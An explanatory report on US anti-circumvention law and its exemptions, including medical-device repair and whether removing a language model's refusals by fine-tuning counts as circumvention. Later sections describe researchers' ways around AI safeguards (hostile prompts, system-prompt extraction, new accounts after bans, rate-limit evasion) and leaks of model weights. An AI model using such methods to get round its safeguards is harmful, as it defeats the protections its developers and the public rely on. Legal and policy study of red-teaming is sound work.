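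The Register must also consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on communications policy. The NTIA attends the hearings and comments in writing on each proposal, but the Register can disagree. She sends a recommendation, with draft wording, to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the final rule. Robert Kerwin, general counsel of IAMERS, a trade group for independent medical-equipment companies, notes that the Librarian usually follows the recommendation. Mullin (2026) reports in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* that a bill the House of Representatives passed in June 2026 would change who controls the Office.

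The proceeding that ended in October 2024 took more than 16 months from the first notice to the final rule. The Office received 38 petitions to renew exemptions and 11 for new or broader ones, which it sorted into seven classes, one of them for research on AI models. It then received about 50 written submissions and held three days of online hearings, where 41 people spoke for 19 groups.

The Register recommends an exemption only if the evidence shows that the ban will more likely than not hinder noninfringing uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. A noninfringing use is one that copyright law already allows, often because it counts as fair use. Supporters therefore have to show that the use is probably lawful and that the lock prevents it. If people can easily do the same thing without breaking a lock, the request fails. A class must be based on a kind of work, such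 as the programs inside medical devices, but the Office can narrow it to certain users or purposes.

The statute lists five factors for the Librarian to examine:

1. whether the works are available for use
2. whether they are available for nonprofit archiving, preservation and education
3. how the ban affects criticism, news reporting, teaching and research
4. how circumvention would affect the market for the works or their value
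5. anything else the Librarian considers appropriate

Public safety isn't on the list, though the last factor allows it to be considered. The Office has mostly declined to do so. When manufacturers argued in 2024 that the medical-repair exemption undermined the Food and Drug Administration's standards, the Register replied that the Office generally leaves other regulatory schemes out of its analysis and that an exemption doesn't excuse anyone from other laws. In 2015, the Librarian made a partial concession to the Environmental Protection Agency, which had objected to the exemption for vehicles, by delaying that exemption for a year so that other agencies could prepare.

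The Office's position makes sense for an agency of copyright lawyers, who have no special knowledge of ventilators or exhaust gases, but it means someone else has to deal with the danger, as regulators already do for scanners and tractors. Where no regulator does, an exemption would remove the legal barrier to a dangerous act without anyone having considered whether that was wise.

### Expiry and renewal

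Every exemption lapses after three years unless the Librarian adopts it again. Until the 2018 proceeding, supporters had to prove their whole case again each time. The Office now lets them sign a short declaration saying they know from experience that people still need the exemption, and that nothing important has changed since the Office last examined the evidence. One or two paragraphs of explanation are usually enough.

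Opponents can stop this streamlined renewal only with evidence that the old record is no longer reliable, which the Office calls meaningful opposition. A new court decision or a change in how companies sell the work might qualify, but speculation or a complaint that some users might break the rules does not. In 2024 two organisations jointly opposed renewing the exemption for text and data mining of films, but the Register thought they had misunderstood her earlier findings and recommended renewal.

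The streamlined renewal process can be very easy. *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (Weinberg, 2026) describes filing the latest request to renew the 3D-printer exemption. Nobody opposed it, and on 28 October the Office announced that it intended to grant the request. But someone has to file a petition for each renewal. In 2023, nobody did so for an exemption that let people with physical disabilities bypass locks on video games to use other controllers. The Register therefore had no request to recommend, although players presumably still needed the exemption.

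### How conditions are written

The exemption for good-faith security research began in 2015. The Register found that the permanent exceptions described above didn't cover all the legitimate research people wanted to do. The temporary exemption lets researchers break locks on computer programs, on a device they acquired lawfully or on a system whose owner or operator has authorised the work.

The security research exemption covers researchers who act solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. They must work in an environment designed to avoid harm to people. They must use what they learn primarily to make that class of device, or its users, safer, and must not use or store it in a way that makes copyright infringement easier. They don't need a university post, a licence or advance approval. Researchers decide for themselves whether they qualify and have to defend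 that decision only if someone sues.

The Librarian has loosened these conditions over time. The 2015 version covered a few kinds of device, mainly consumer products, vehicles, voting machines and certain medical implants, and required a "controlled" environment. The 2018 version dropped the list of devices and the word "controlled". Until 2021, researchers also lost the exemption if they broke any other law, so a minor breach of a different statute could also make them liable under section 1201. In 2021 the Librarian replaced that condition with a warning that other laws still apply. Nobody opposed renewal in 2024. Because the exemption was temporary, the Office could check whether the harm that opponents predicted had happened before relaxing the rules.

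The exemptions for text and data mining have stricter conditions, because they involve copying whole works in bulk. Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in a large collection, such as changes in how films have portrayed doctors since 1950. Since 2021, researchers at nonprofit universities have been allowed to break the digital locks on films and e-books to build such collections. The university must own its copies or hold a licence without a time limit. It must also protect the collection with security measures that copyright owners have agreed to or, failing that, with those it uses for its own highly confidential information. It must describe these measures to any copyright owner who makes a reasonable request.

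At first, researchers from other universities could use a collection only to collaborate on a project or replicate its results. In 2024 researchers asked for more freedom to share, because otherwise each university would have to buy the same works and break the same digital locks. Publishers and film companies feared that copies would spread. The Librarian allowed researchers at other nonprofit universities to run their own independent projects on a collection. They must use verified credentials and a secure connection to the university that hosts it, which may not send them copies.

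This compromise lets researchers use something without possessing a copy of it. If a visiting researcher behaves badly, the host can close the account, and the researcher is left with no copy. The host has to pay for the computers and staff needed to serve people from elsewhere. Scholars without a university are still excluded, even if they are careful.

The Copyright Office can also clarify the scope of an exemption without changing its wording. In 2026, a publishers' association raised concerns about AI when the text-mining exemptions came up for renewal. The Office replied that breaking locks to compile training data for AI models "is permitted by the exemption", according to an investment newsletter that quotes the Office's notice (Gayed, 2026, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*). This applies only to researchers who meet all the other conditions.

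### Medical devices: from petition to appeal

Two independent service companies, Summit Imaging and Transtate Equipment, asked for the medical-repair exemption in the proceeding that ended in 2021. They wanted to get past locks to diagnose, maintain and repair devices, and to read the manuals and other files stored on them. According to TechNation, opponents replied that hospitals could already get adequate repairs from authorised providers. The Librarian granted the exemption that October, without limiting who may do the work. It covers the programs that control a lawfully acquired medical device, along with related data files, when breaking the lock is a necessary step in the repair.

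Two trade associations representing manufacturers, AdvaMed and the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, sued in February 2022. A federal district court dismissed the case in 2023, partly because it thought the Library of Congress was immune from this kind of lawsuit. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, disagreed. It held that exemptions under section 1201 are subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down agency decisions that are arbitrary or unlawful. Judges can now review the Librarian's reasoning, which should matter as much to petitioners who are denied exemptions as to manufacturers.

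The Librarian renewed the exemption in October 2024, and the manufacturers added the renewal to their lawsuit. In July 2025 Judge Beryl Howell ruled for the Library and praised its "thorough and well-reasoned explanations", as Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Hacking Exemption for Medical Device Repair Upheld Again* (2025) reported. The D.C. Circuit upheld her decision on 1 September 2026 in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), which LAW.co reproduces.

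The appeals court asked whether the Librarian had reached a reasonable conclusion from the evidence in the rulemaking, rather than deciding for itself whether repairing a scanner is fair use. The manufacturers had to show that the Librarian's conclusion was unreasonable. The court went through each of the four factors that determine fair use under the Copyright Act.

**Purpose and character of the use.** A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or character. The manufacturers relied on a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, which was based on another artist's photograph. In that case, the Supreme Court said that a commercial use which shares the original's purpose will usually count against fair use. The manufacturers argued that their repair software is made for repairs, so independent repair companies use it for its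 original purpose. But they had put no evidence of separate repair software into the record, and one association had told the Copyright Office that the original purpose was "operating a medical device or system". The court therefore accepted the Librarian's view that using operating software to repair a broken machine was a new purpose. Repair companies make money by charging for labour and expertise, not for copies of the software.

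The nature of the work favoured fair use. Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a program that runs a scanner, and both sides agreed that the software was functional.

On the amount used, the manufacturers complained that repairers copy the whole program. The court replied that copying a whole work can be fair if a legitimate purpose requires it. The Register had given this factor little weight, and the manufacturers did not develop an argument that repairers copied more than they needed.

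The manufacturers said that independent repairers took business from the manufacturers' technicians and destroyed the market for software licences. The court distinguished the market for repairs from the market for the copyrighted work. Copyright isn't meant to protect the revenue a manufacturer loses when a competitor does the repairs. Hospitals get the software with the machine, and one of the associations had told the Copyright Office that no independent market for imaging software existed. The exemption also doesn't let repairers keep extra copies for use on other devices.

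The reasoning about market harm is convincing. The claim that repair is transformative is weaker, since a technician runs the scanner's software to make the scanner work as it did before, which is somewhat hard to see as a new purpose. But the court only had to find the Librarian's view reasonable, and the manufacturers had offered very little evidence for any other. They lost mainly because of what they had left out of the record, and from that they could tell what to file next.

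### Back to full review

They had less than four weeks before comments on renewal petitions were due on 28 September, in a proceeding that had opened in June. AdvaMed, the device maker Philips and a group of entertainment trade associations opposed the medical exemption. AdvaMed filed sworn statements from industry executives, who said that diagnostic software and maintenance documents are different works from the software that runs a device. According to Gayed's account of the filings, manufacturers put separate locks on these materials and license or sell them separately.

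On 28 October the Copyright Office announced that it would recommend renewing every exemption for which it had received a renewal request, except this one. According to Gayed, the Office thought the opponents' filings might make the old record unreliable. The exemption will now go through the full process as if it were new, alongside proposals to expand it.

The notice shifts the burden of proof from opponents of the exemption to the repair companies. Instead of opponents having to show that circumstances have changed, as in a streamlined renewal, the companies must prove again that their use is probably lawful and that locks prevent it. The notice isn't a finding that the manufacturers are right, and the current exemption remains in force until October 2027.

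| Date | Step in the current rulemaking |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | The Copyright Office opens the proceeding |
| 24 August 2026 | Petitions due, both for renewals and for new exemptions |
| 28 September 2026 | Comments on renewal petitions due |
| 28 October 2026 | The Office announces its plans for renewals and ten classes for full review |
| 7 December 2026 | Supporters' evidence due |
| 22 February 2027 | Opponents' evidence due |
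| 22 March 2027 | Replies due |
| Spring 2027 | Hearings |
| October 2027 | New exemptions take effect, for three years |

Most of these dates come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office received 43 renewal petitions, and Gayed counts another 25 for new or broader exemptions. The ten classes include captioning, video games, and smart televisions whose owners want to remove software that tracks what they watch. Medical-device repair is part of a broad repair class. Van der Sar, in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content*, describes a petition for permission to make replacement copies of films on disc, filed after a streaming service shut down and its customers lost the digital copies that had come with their discs.

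If the Office accepts AdvaMed's distinction, two of the four factors could change. Using diagnostic software to diagnose a fault is hard to describe as a new purpose, and a repair company that bypasses the lock may be avoiding a licence fee it would otherwise have paid. But the manufacturers will have to explain why one of their associations previously told the Office that the software had no independent market. They also profit from the arrangement they describe. Trimedx, a repair company, told the Office that locks had left it to choose between the manufacturer's service, at inflated prices, and a device that didn't work.

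The Office could also split the exemption. It said in its June notice that new evidence may cast doubt on only part of an exemption, so it might continue to allow access to operating software but exclude separately licensed diagnostic programs. Technicians could then lawfully access a machine's operating software without being able to use the program that identifies faults, which for many repairs would be close to having no exemption.

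Safety has played almost no part in this dispute. It is now about whether two pieces of software are one copyrighted work or two, which has little to do with whether an independent technician can safely repair a ventilator. The manufacturers did argue that the exemption conflicts with federal policy on medical cybersecurity, but the Food and Drug Administration told the Copyright Office in 2021 that it did not think an exemption limited to repair would necessarily endanger devices.

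### New Zealand's trusted intermediaries

New Zealand's Copyright Act 1994, as amended in 2008, restricts the supply of circumvention tools and services when the supplier knows, or has reason to believe, that someone will use them to infringe copyright. Breaking a digital lock is not in itself unlawful, and people may use a circumvention tool for anything copyright law permits.

The Act also provides for people who have a lawful purpose but no tool, through "qualified persons". These are librarians of certain libraries, archivists, educational establishments and anyone else the government designates. A user who can't get past a lock may first ask the copyright owner for help. If the owner refuses, or doesn't answer within a reasonable time, the user can engage a qualified person to break the lock and carry out the permitted act on their behalf. The qualified person has to make a formal declaration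 before a supplier may provide the tool. The fee may cover only the cost of the service and a reasonable share of overheads.

The design fills the gap in the American system. A lecturer who needs a film clip doesn't have to know how to decrypt a disc, and the tool stays with an institution that has a reputation to lose. The owner also gets a chance to solve the problem first, and nobody has to wait for a national proceeding that takes more than a year. But the Act doesn't require any library to help. The design also suits single tasks, such as extracting a clip, better than continuing work, such as getting into a hospital's scanners whenever they break down. And a qualified person can't help a user whose purpose isn't on the Act's list of permitted acts.

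### The European Union's duty on right holders

European law makes the company that installed the lock responsible for accommodating exempt uses. The EU's 2001 copyright directive requires member states to prohibit circumvention and the supply of tools for it. It also lists certain exceptions to copyright, including some for libraries, teaching, scientific research and people with disabilities. If right holders don't voluntarily enable people to use these exceptions, governments must ensure that they do. For example, a blind reader who has lawful access to a locked e-book should be able to get a usable version from the publisher.

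Member states enforce this differently. Germany lets beneficiaries of an exception sue the right holder for the means to use it. France sends such disputes to its media regulator. The directive doesn't let users break the lock themselves while they wait, so they depend on how well the court or regulator enforces their right. A researcher with a six-month grant may run out of money before getting a decision.

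The duty also has large gaps. The 2001 directive exempted works that people obtain on demand over the internet under agreed terms, which now include much of what people read and watch. A 2019 directive removed that exemption for text and data mining by research organisations and for some teaching and preservation. Computer programs fall under a separate directive that doesn't contain the duty, so a European hospital can't use the duty to demand access to a scanner's software.

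The American and New Zealand systems both depend on someone other than the right holder being able to open the lock. Programs that decrypt film discs are easy to find, but a device that accepts only commands signed with the manufacturer's secret key is harder to unlock. Even with permission, a hospital or any librarian it engages may be unable to break such a lock, and the only practical remedy may be to require the manufacturer to open it.

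## Is fine-tuning past a safeguard circumvention?

A hospital that needs an exemption to break the lock on its own scanner might suppose that it also needs one to train the refusals out of a language model. It probably doesn't. A developer that wanted to use section 1201 against the hospital would have to establish five things:

1. The weights are a work protected by copyright.
2. The safeguard is a technological measure.
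3. The safeguard controls access to the weights.
4. Fine-tuning the safeguard away is circumvention.
5. No exception or exemption covers what the hospital did.

If any of these claims is false, the argument fails. American officials considered most of them in 2024, when researchers asked for an exemption to study AI models. The Register of Copyrights advised against the exemption and gave her reasons in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

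### Are the weights a copyrighted work?

The Register wrote that the copyright status of generative AI models "has not been conclusively determined". American copyright requires a human author, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and an automatic procedure, rather than a person, set the 27 billion numbers in Gemma 2 27B.

A developer could reply that copyright protects compiled programs, which are automatically translated into a form that a computer can run, even though programmers don't choose the individual instructions in them either. The comparison is imperfect, because a compiled program translates something a person wrote, while weights mostly reflect patterns in other people's text. Still, the developer's staff chose the training data and the model's design, and a court might find enough creativity in those choices for copyright to protect the weights.

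Developers have a stronger copyright claim to the programs around a hosted model. The Register thought copyright probably protects at least some of those that provide the interface, filter text and enforce usage limits. But a hospital that runs a downloaded model doesn't need these programs.

### Does the safeguard control access to anything?

Trained refusals are engineered, so it is easy to grant that they are a technological measure of some kind. Filtering training data is harder to describe that way, because it keeps information, such as facts about a pathogen, out of the model instead of restricting access to information the model contains. Filtering therefore fits the statute worst, although it has resisted fine-tuning better than other safeguards so far.

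The measure must also "effectively" control access to a work. Under the statute, it does this if it ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Passwords and key-based encryption work this way.

The Register sorted AI safeguards into three kinds: separate filters, hidden instructions that the company adds to a user's prompt, and alignment training (further training to make a model behave as its developer wants). She concluded that none of them controls access in the statutory sense, because users don't need a key and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get an answer. She also noted that the safeguards are imprecise, citing a test in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing content even without an attack.

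The imprecision alone proves little, since American courts have treated DVD encryption as an effective control even though people broke it easily. The lack of a key is a better reason to doubt that the safeguard is an access control, but a developer could add a key by training a model to answer dangerous questions only when the prompt contained a secret password. That would look much more like an access control, though it would still be unclear what the password gave access to.

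The hospital already has the weights. It can open the file and read every number, whether or not the model refuses its questions. The refusal is encoded in the values of some of those weights, not in a wrapper around them. Fine-tuning can't be how the hospital gets access, because a program has to load the weights before it can calculate the changes that remove the refusal. A customer who pays for fine-tuning on a hosted model doesn't gain access to the weights either, since the company does the training on its own computers and keeps the file.

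A federal appeals court considered a similar situation in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark's printers checked whether a toner cartridge was approved, and a rival sold chips that passed the check. Lexmark argued that the chips circumvented an access control on its printer software. The court disagreed, because anyone who bought the printer could read that software from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

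A developer would do better to rely on *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), from a different appeals court. Players of World of Warcraft had the game's code on their own computers, but the court held that Blizzard's anti-cheating software controlled access to the game as players experienced it live on Blizzard's servers. By analogy, a refusal might control access to a model's answers. But Blizzard owned the copyright in the scenes and sounds that its software protected. An answer about how to culture a bacterium consists mostly of facts, which nobody can own, and it may have no copyright at all if no human wrote it.

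The most plausible example of circumvention came from the NTIA, which advises the Register. Companies often give a hosted model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and train the model not to reveal them. These instructions may be copyrighted. In its letter to the U.S. Copyright Office, the NTIA argued that a researcher who tricked the model into revealing them would be circumventing a technological measure. The Register thought this unlikely on the evidence she had, but in this example there is at least a protected work behind the safeguard. The example has little bearing on a downloaded model, whose user writes the system prompt.

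### Removal, permission and exceptions

If a refusal did control access, fine-tuning it away would fit the ordinary meaning of "remove" or "impair". But harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a hospital that trained a model on discharge letters could break the law by accident. The Register cited this side effect as one reason to doubt that alignment training is an effective control, and wrote that a claim based on fine-tuning "would encounter several challenges". She discussed fine-tuning in only a few sentences, because the researchers had mentioned it only briefly, and her discussion doesn't bind a court.

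Circumvention also has to happen without the copyright owner's authority. A developer that releases weights under the MIT licence has given everyone permission to modify them, so it would have trouble arguing that a modification was unauthorised.

Locks that make all further training slow or unstable don't control access, because people can still read and run the weights. But they hinder anyone who wants to make a modified version, and if the weights are copyrighted, making modified versions is one of the owner's exclusive rights. Section 1201 has a separate rule for measures that protect such rights, which bans supplying tools to get past them but not getting past them. A laboratory that defeated a training lock on its own would not violate that rule, though it might infringe copyright if the licence didn't allow modification. Someone who published a program for defeating the lock would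 be at greater risk.

Section 1201 would clearly matter if a developer supplied encrypted weights, for example inside a medical device, and kept the key from the owner, because decrypting a protected work without permission is the most obvious case of circumvention.

If a court accepted the rest of the developer's argument, few lawful users could rely on an exception. The security research exemption covers people who look for security flaws in good faith. The NTIA suggested that biased or infringing output might count as such a flaw. The Register declined to read the exemption that way, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand it. Even the broader reading wouldn't have helped the hospital, because it wants to use the model rather than look for flaws in it.

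The developer's case is therefore weak, mainly because the user already has everything the safeguard supposedly locks. This helps the hospital, but it also helps people whom the public might want to stop. If a refusal isn't an access control, an add-on that removes it isn't a circumvention tool, and section 1201 does little to prevent anyone from publishing one.

### The 2024 petition

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to circumvent measures that control access to generative AI models, "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He was concerned that the models could worsen unfair treatment related to race, gender and ethnicity.

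Weiss's supporters thought his request was too narrow. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for good-faith hacking, proposed an exemption for "alignment" research and later changed the word to "trustworthiness". The new term covered tests for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful output. Some supporters also wanted to include AI that doesn't generate text or images, such as facial recognition. Weiss agreed to the wider purpose.

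They based their draft on the security research exemption and kept its main conditions, except that researchers would have to use their findings mainly to make the AI system more trustworthy. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, and researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford supported the proposal. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research.

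The opposition came from two organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, an association of app developers, and trade groups for film, music, news and video games. No AI developer filed an objection in its own name. The opponents said the supporters hadn't identified any access control they needed to break. They also said the proposal was too broad. Manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, so an exemption for any device with AI in it might let people break the copy protection on films.

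At an online hearing on 17 April 2024, recorded in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), Hacking Policy Council founder Harley Geiger described a researcher who tests a hosted model for discrimination and loses her account when the company notices. Geiger considered it circumvention if she then opens another account with a new email address, perhaps a new credit card, and software that disguises where she is connecting from.

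David Taylor, who represented one of the DVD organisations, replied that the only password circumvention he knew of was a brute-force attack, in which someone tries passwords until one works. He said that Section 1201 didn't govern breaches of a company's terms of use and that the rulemaking couldn't address them. Steven Englund, who represented the entertainment and news groups, added that limits on accounts and usage stop some users from taking scarce computing power from others.

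Morgan Reed, of the app association, asked whether the researchers only wanted to avoid a copyright lawsuit or thought companies should have to give them access. He said that an unannounced tester looks like a malicious hacker to a company. Geiger answered that companies could still suspend accounts. He was right about the law, but this meant the exemption would not have solved the problem in his own example.

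### Why the Register refused

The Register first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that companies host. Supporters had mentioned research on open-weight models but gave no example of such research that the law had hindered. One study they submitted instead explained that independent researchers concentrated on Meta's open models because they could test downloaded weights without losing their accounts.

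She also found a contradiction in the draft. It applied only to research on the user's own lawfully acquired device or on a system whose owner or operator had authorised the work. But researchers wanted to test hosted systems without authorisation, and if the company had authorised them, they wouldn't have needed an exemption.

She accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright law. If it involved any copying that required a defence, all four fair-use factors would favour the researchers. But an exemption is available only if section 1201 is what stands in the way, and she concluded that it wasn't. The NTIA agreed with her about most of the techniques:

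| What the researcher does | Register's view | NTIA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | Not circumvention | Not circumvention |
| Gets around a limit on how often users may send requests | Probably not circumvention | Probably not circumvention |
| Uses a prompt that defeats a safeguard | Probably not circumvention | Sometimes circumvention |

A researcher who opens a new account enters a valid password, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, isn't circumvention. The NTIA warned that the opposite rule could make anyone who rejoined an online service after a suspension a potential criminal. Rate limits don't require a key, because they only make users wait. OpenAI's own documentation explains one of the supposed ways around them, which was to pause for longer after each error.

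The evidence of harm was also thin. Researchers in one study cut back their tests of Baidu's chatbot Ernie because repeated attempts to defeat its safeguards led to suspensions, but they didn't mention section 1201. The image-generation company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he investigated whether its model copied films. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, although the company banned those too and kept his subscription fees. The Register saw no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with a claim under section 1201.

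Supporters said that fear of the law discouraged people from starting such projects. The NTIA believed them and pointed out that the penalties under section 1201 can be much heavier than those for breaking a user agreement. The Register wanted examples, which is a demanding standard because a project that nobody starts leaves little trace. But she also thought that the law didn't apply to most of this work, in which case a clear statement would reassure researchers better than an exemption. She argued that an exemption might even have done harm by implying that everyone outside it was breaking the law.

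The Register also objected to the NTIA's version, which dropped the requirement that researchers have lawful access or the operator's permission. Running a large model is expensive, and researchers would be using someone else's servers. She said she would have to consider the cost to the companies and whether it would affect the free or cheap services they offer. Neither concern applies when researchers run a downloaded model on their own computers.

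She suggested that Congress might want to act, and encouraged researchers to take part in the next rulemaking if they could show that section 1201 itself was the problem. The U.S. Copyright Office has since stopped accepting petitions for that rulemaking, so anyone with a new request must wait for the one after it.

### A partial win

The researchers' supporters had asked for an exemption or, failing that, a statement that they didn't need one, and they got most of that statement. In an article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Geiger and Tanvi Chopra called the Register's reasoning "actually good news". If a company threatens to sue a researcher under section 1201 for using a hostile prompt, opening a new account or evading a rate limit, the researcher can now cite the Register, the government's copyright expert, in reply.

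Geiger helped to run the campaign he was assessing, but he is frank about what it didn't achieve. A statement of opinion gives less protection than an exemption, which settles the matter for three years. Breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably remains illegal. Geiger also leaves fine-tuning off his list of cleared techniques, which is appropriately cautious given how briefly the Register discussed it.

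The decision has limited importance for people who adapt open-weight models. The Register treated their work as largely unhindered because anyone could download the weights and do as they liked with them. Tamper resistance would make it hard to teach these models anything new, and an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't solve that problem because it would only give people permission to train them.

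### Contracts, bans and computer-misuse law

The restrictions that affect most users come from contracts. Some developers release open weights under terms much stricter than the MIT licence. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2, for example, forbids users from intentionally removing safety measures. Lawyers would probably advise a hospital to comply with such a term, even if the model's refusals were easy to train away.

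The legal force of such a licence depends partly on whether the weights are copyrighted. If they are, people need the developer's permission to copy or modify them, and even someone who got the file from a friend could infringe by ignoring the conditions. If they aren't, the developer has to rely on contract law, which generally binds only those who agreed to the terms. People who never agreed could then share an unlocked copy without owing the developer anything. Uncertainty about copyright therefore weakens the licence mainly against these people, who were already unlikely to obey it.

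The company behind a hosted model can enforce its terms by closing a user's account, without going to court. A ban takes effect at once and needs little proof, and the user may have no way to appeal. Academic researchers told the Copyright Office that the risk of losing an account could deter them from safety testing, because they relied on the same accounts for other studies. They also had problems when companies changed models during a study without announcing it, or stopped supplying detailed outputs, such as the scores a model gives to each possible next word.

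Computer-misuse law is a smaller risk than it used to be. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to give false information to employment websites to test whether the sites discriminated by race or gender. A federal district court held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service isn't a crime under the Act. The next year, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the Act, partly because it would have made criminals of millions of ordinary people who break rules about computer use. People can still be prosecuted for breaking into another user's account or tampering with a company's servers. But a laboratory that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own machines isn't accessing anyone else's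 computer, so the Act has little relevance.

### Safe harbours

Shayne Longpre, who spoke at the 2024 hearing, and more than 20 other researchers proposed protections against both lawsuits and account bans in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and to protect those people's accounts (a technical safe harbour). Both are necessary because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a project by closing an account. More than 350 researchers signed an open letter supporting such protections.

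In January 2026 HackerOne published a framework that companies can adopt for the same purpose. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to relax conflicting terms of service to a limited extent. Both section 1201 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act apply to people who act without permission, so this authorisation removes much of the legal risk under either statute. But the framework is voluntary, and a company can give permission only for systems that it owns or controls.

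Legislation could protect researchers whose targets won't cooperate, but none of the ten state AI bills in one comparison included a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. A penetration tester might want a model that doesn't refuse this kind of work.

Safe harbours of this kind mainly help people who study a model's faults. A safety researcher who strips out refusals to test a defence could benefit, but the infectious-disease laboratory wants to use its adapted model on patients' results for years, which is not research into the model's faults. The laboratory would need a licence that allows the change and, if the safeguard is tamper-resistant, an unlocked model or other practical help from the developer.

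## Exemption mechanisms for models

A legal exemption gives someone permission to adapt a model, but not the technical means to do it. Permission is often enough while safeguards are easy to remove. If tamper resistance improves, an exemption will need to come with a means of adapting the model, and whoever supplies that means will want to know who is getting it.

Five mechanisms are worth comparing:

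| Mechanism | Who qualifies | What they receive | How misuse comes to light | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission by purpose | Anyone who meets stated conditions | A legal right to change the model | Usually through harm or a complaint | A lawsuit, which leaves the files where they are |
| Verified access | People and organisations the provider approves | A hosted model with fewer restrictions | The provider monitors requests and answers | The provider closes the access |
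| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers the provider accepts | Use of an adapted model, without its weights | Checks on the data, the result and later use | The provider withdraws the model |
| Selective unlocking | Approved users | A missing part of the model | Monitoring if the part stays hosted, little otherwise | Reliably only if the part stays hosted |
| State licence | Named people at inspected premises | The right to hold unlocked weights | Inspections, records and compulsory reports | The authority suspends the licence |

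### Leakage

Leakage occurs when an unlocked model, or the means to unlock one, spreads beyond the people allowed to have it, and a single copy is enough to start it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had watermarked that copy, which may help trace a leak but can't undo it.

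The risk grows with the number of people who hold the weights. If each of n holders has an independent chance p of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, a leak occurs in about 10% of years with ten holders and about 63% with a hundred. These figures are only illustrative, since real holders differ in how careful they are. But careful holders can't make up for a careless one, because a single leak ends the restriction for everyone.

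Hosted access fails more gradually. Someone can steal an approved user's password, or a customer can collect the model's answers and train another model on them. The provider might notice either, and closing the account stops further damage. This difference explains most of what developers currently offer.

### Permission by purpose

The easiest mechanism to administer is a rule that lets people change a model for stated purposes without screening them in advance, like the copyright exemption for security research. A developer could write such a rule into a licence that otherwise forbids removing safeguards. Users would judge for themselves whether they qualified, as researchers do under the copyright exemption, so the rule would cover people whom most other mechanisms miss.

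Permission alone doesn't give people a way to adapt a tamper-resistant model. The developer could publish one with the permission, such as the training data it had withheld or an add-on that restores the missing subject, but then people with excluded purposes would have it too. If a safeguard works, permission without screening therefore either changes very little or gives up the protection. It suits safeguards that are easy to remove anyway, and models that would do little harm without them.

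### Verified access for security work

Under verified access, a provider applies fewer restrictions to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes on hosted models, so approved users never receive the model weights.

Companies can loosen a hosted model by switching off the filters around it or by training a version that refuses less. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the publicly available Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted users get Mythos. OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, uses both methods. Its Blue tier removes the filters from some general models, and its Red tier adds models with further security training.

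The second step matters much more for offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced techniques, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, so a penetration tester gains almost nothing from Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with Red access, completed 95.0%. The test covers only the most sensitive work, so it is weak evidence of how much Blue helps someone analysing malware.

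Individuals can't normally get access beyond the Blue tier. In August OpenAI described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November it was accepting Red applications only from organisations, though it said some individuals might have access as an exception. Blue reduces refusals mainly on older or smaller models. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest general model in the programme, Blue users get the same safeguards as the public.

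Even organisations with Red access need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest specialised model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of customers would have access at first.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

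| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

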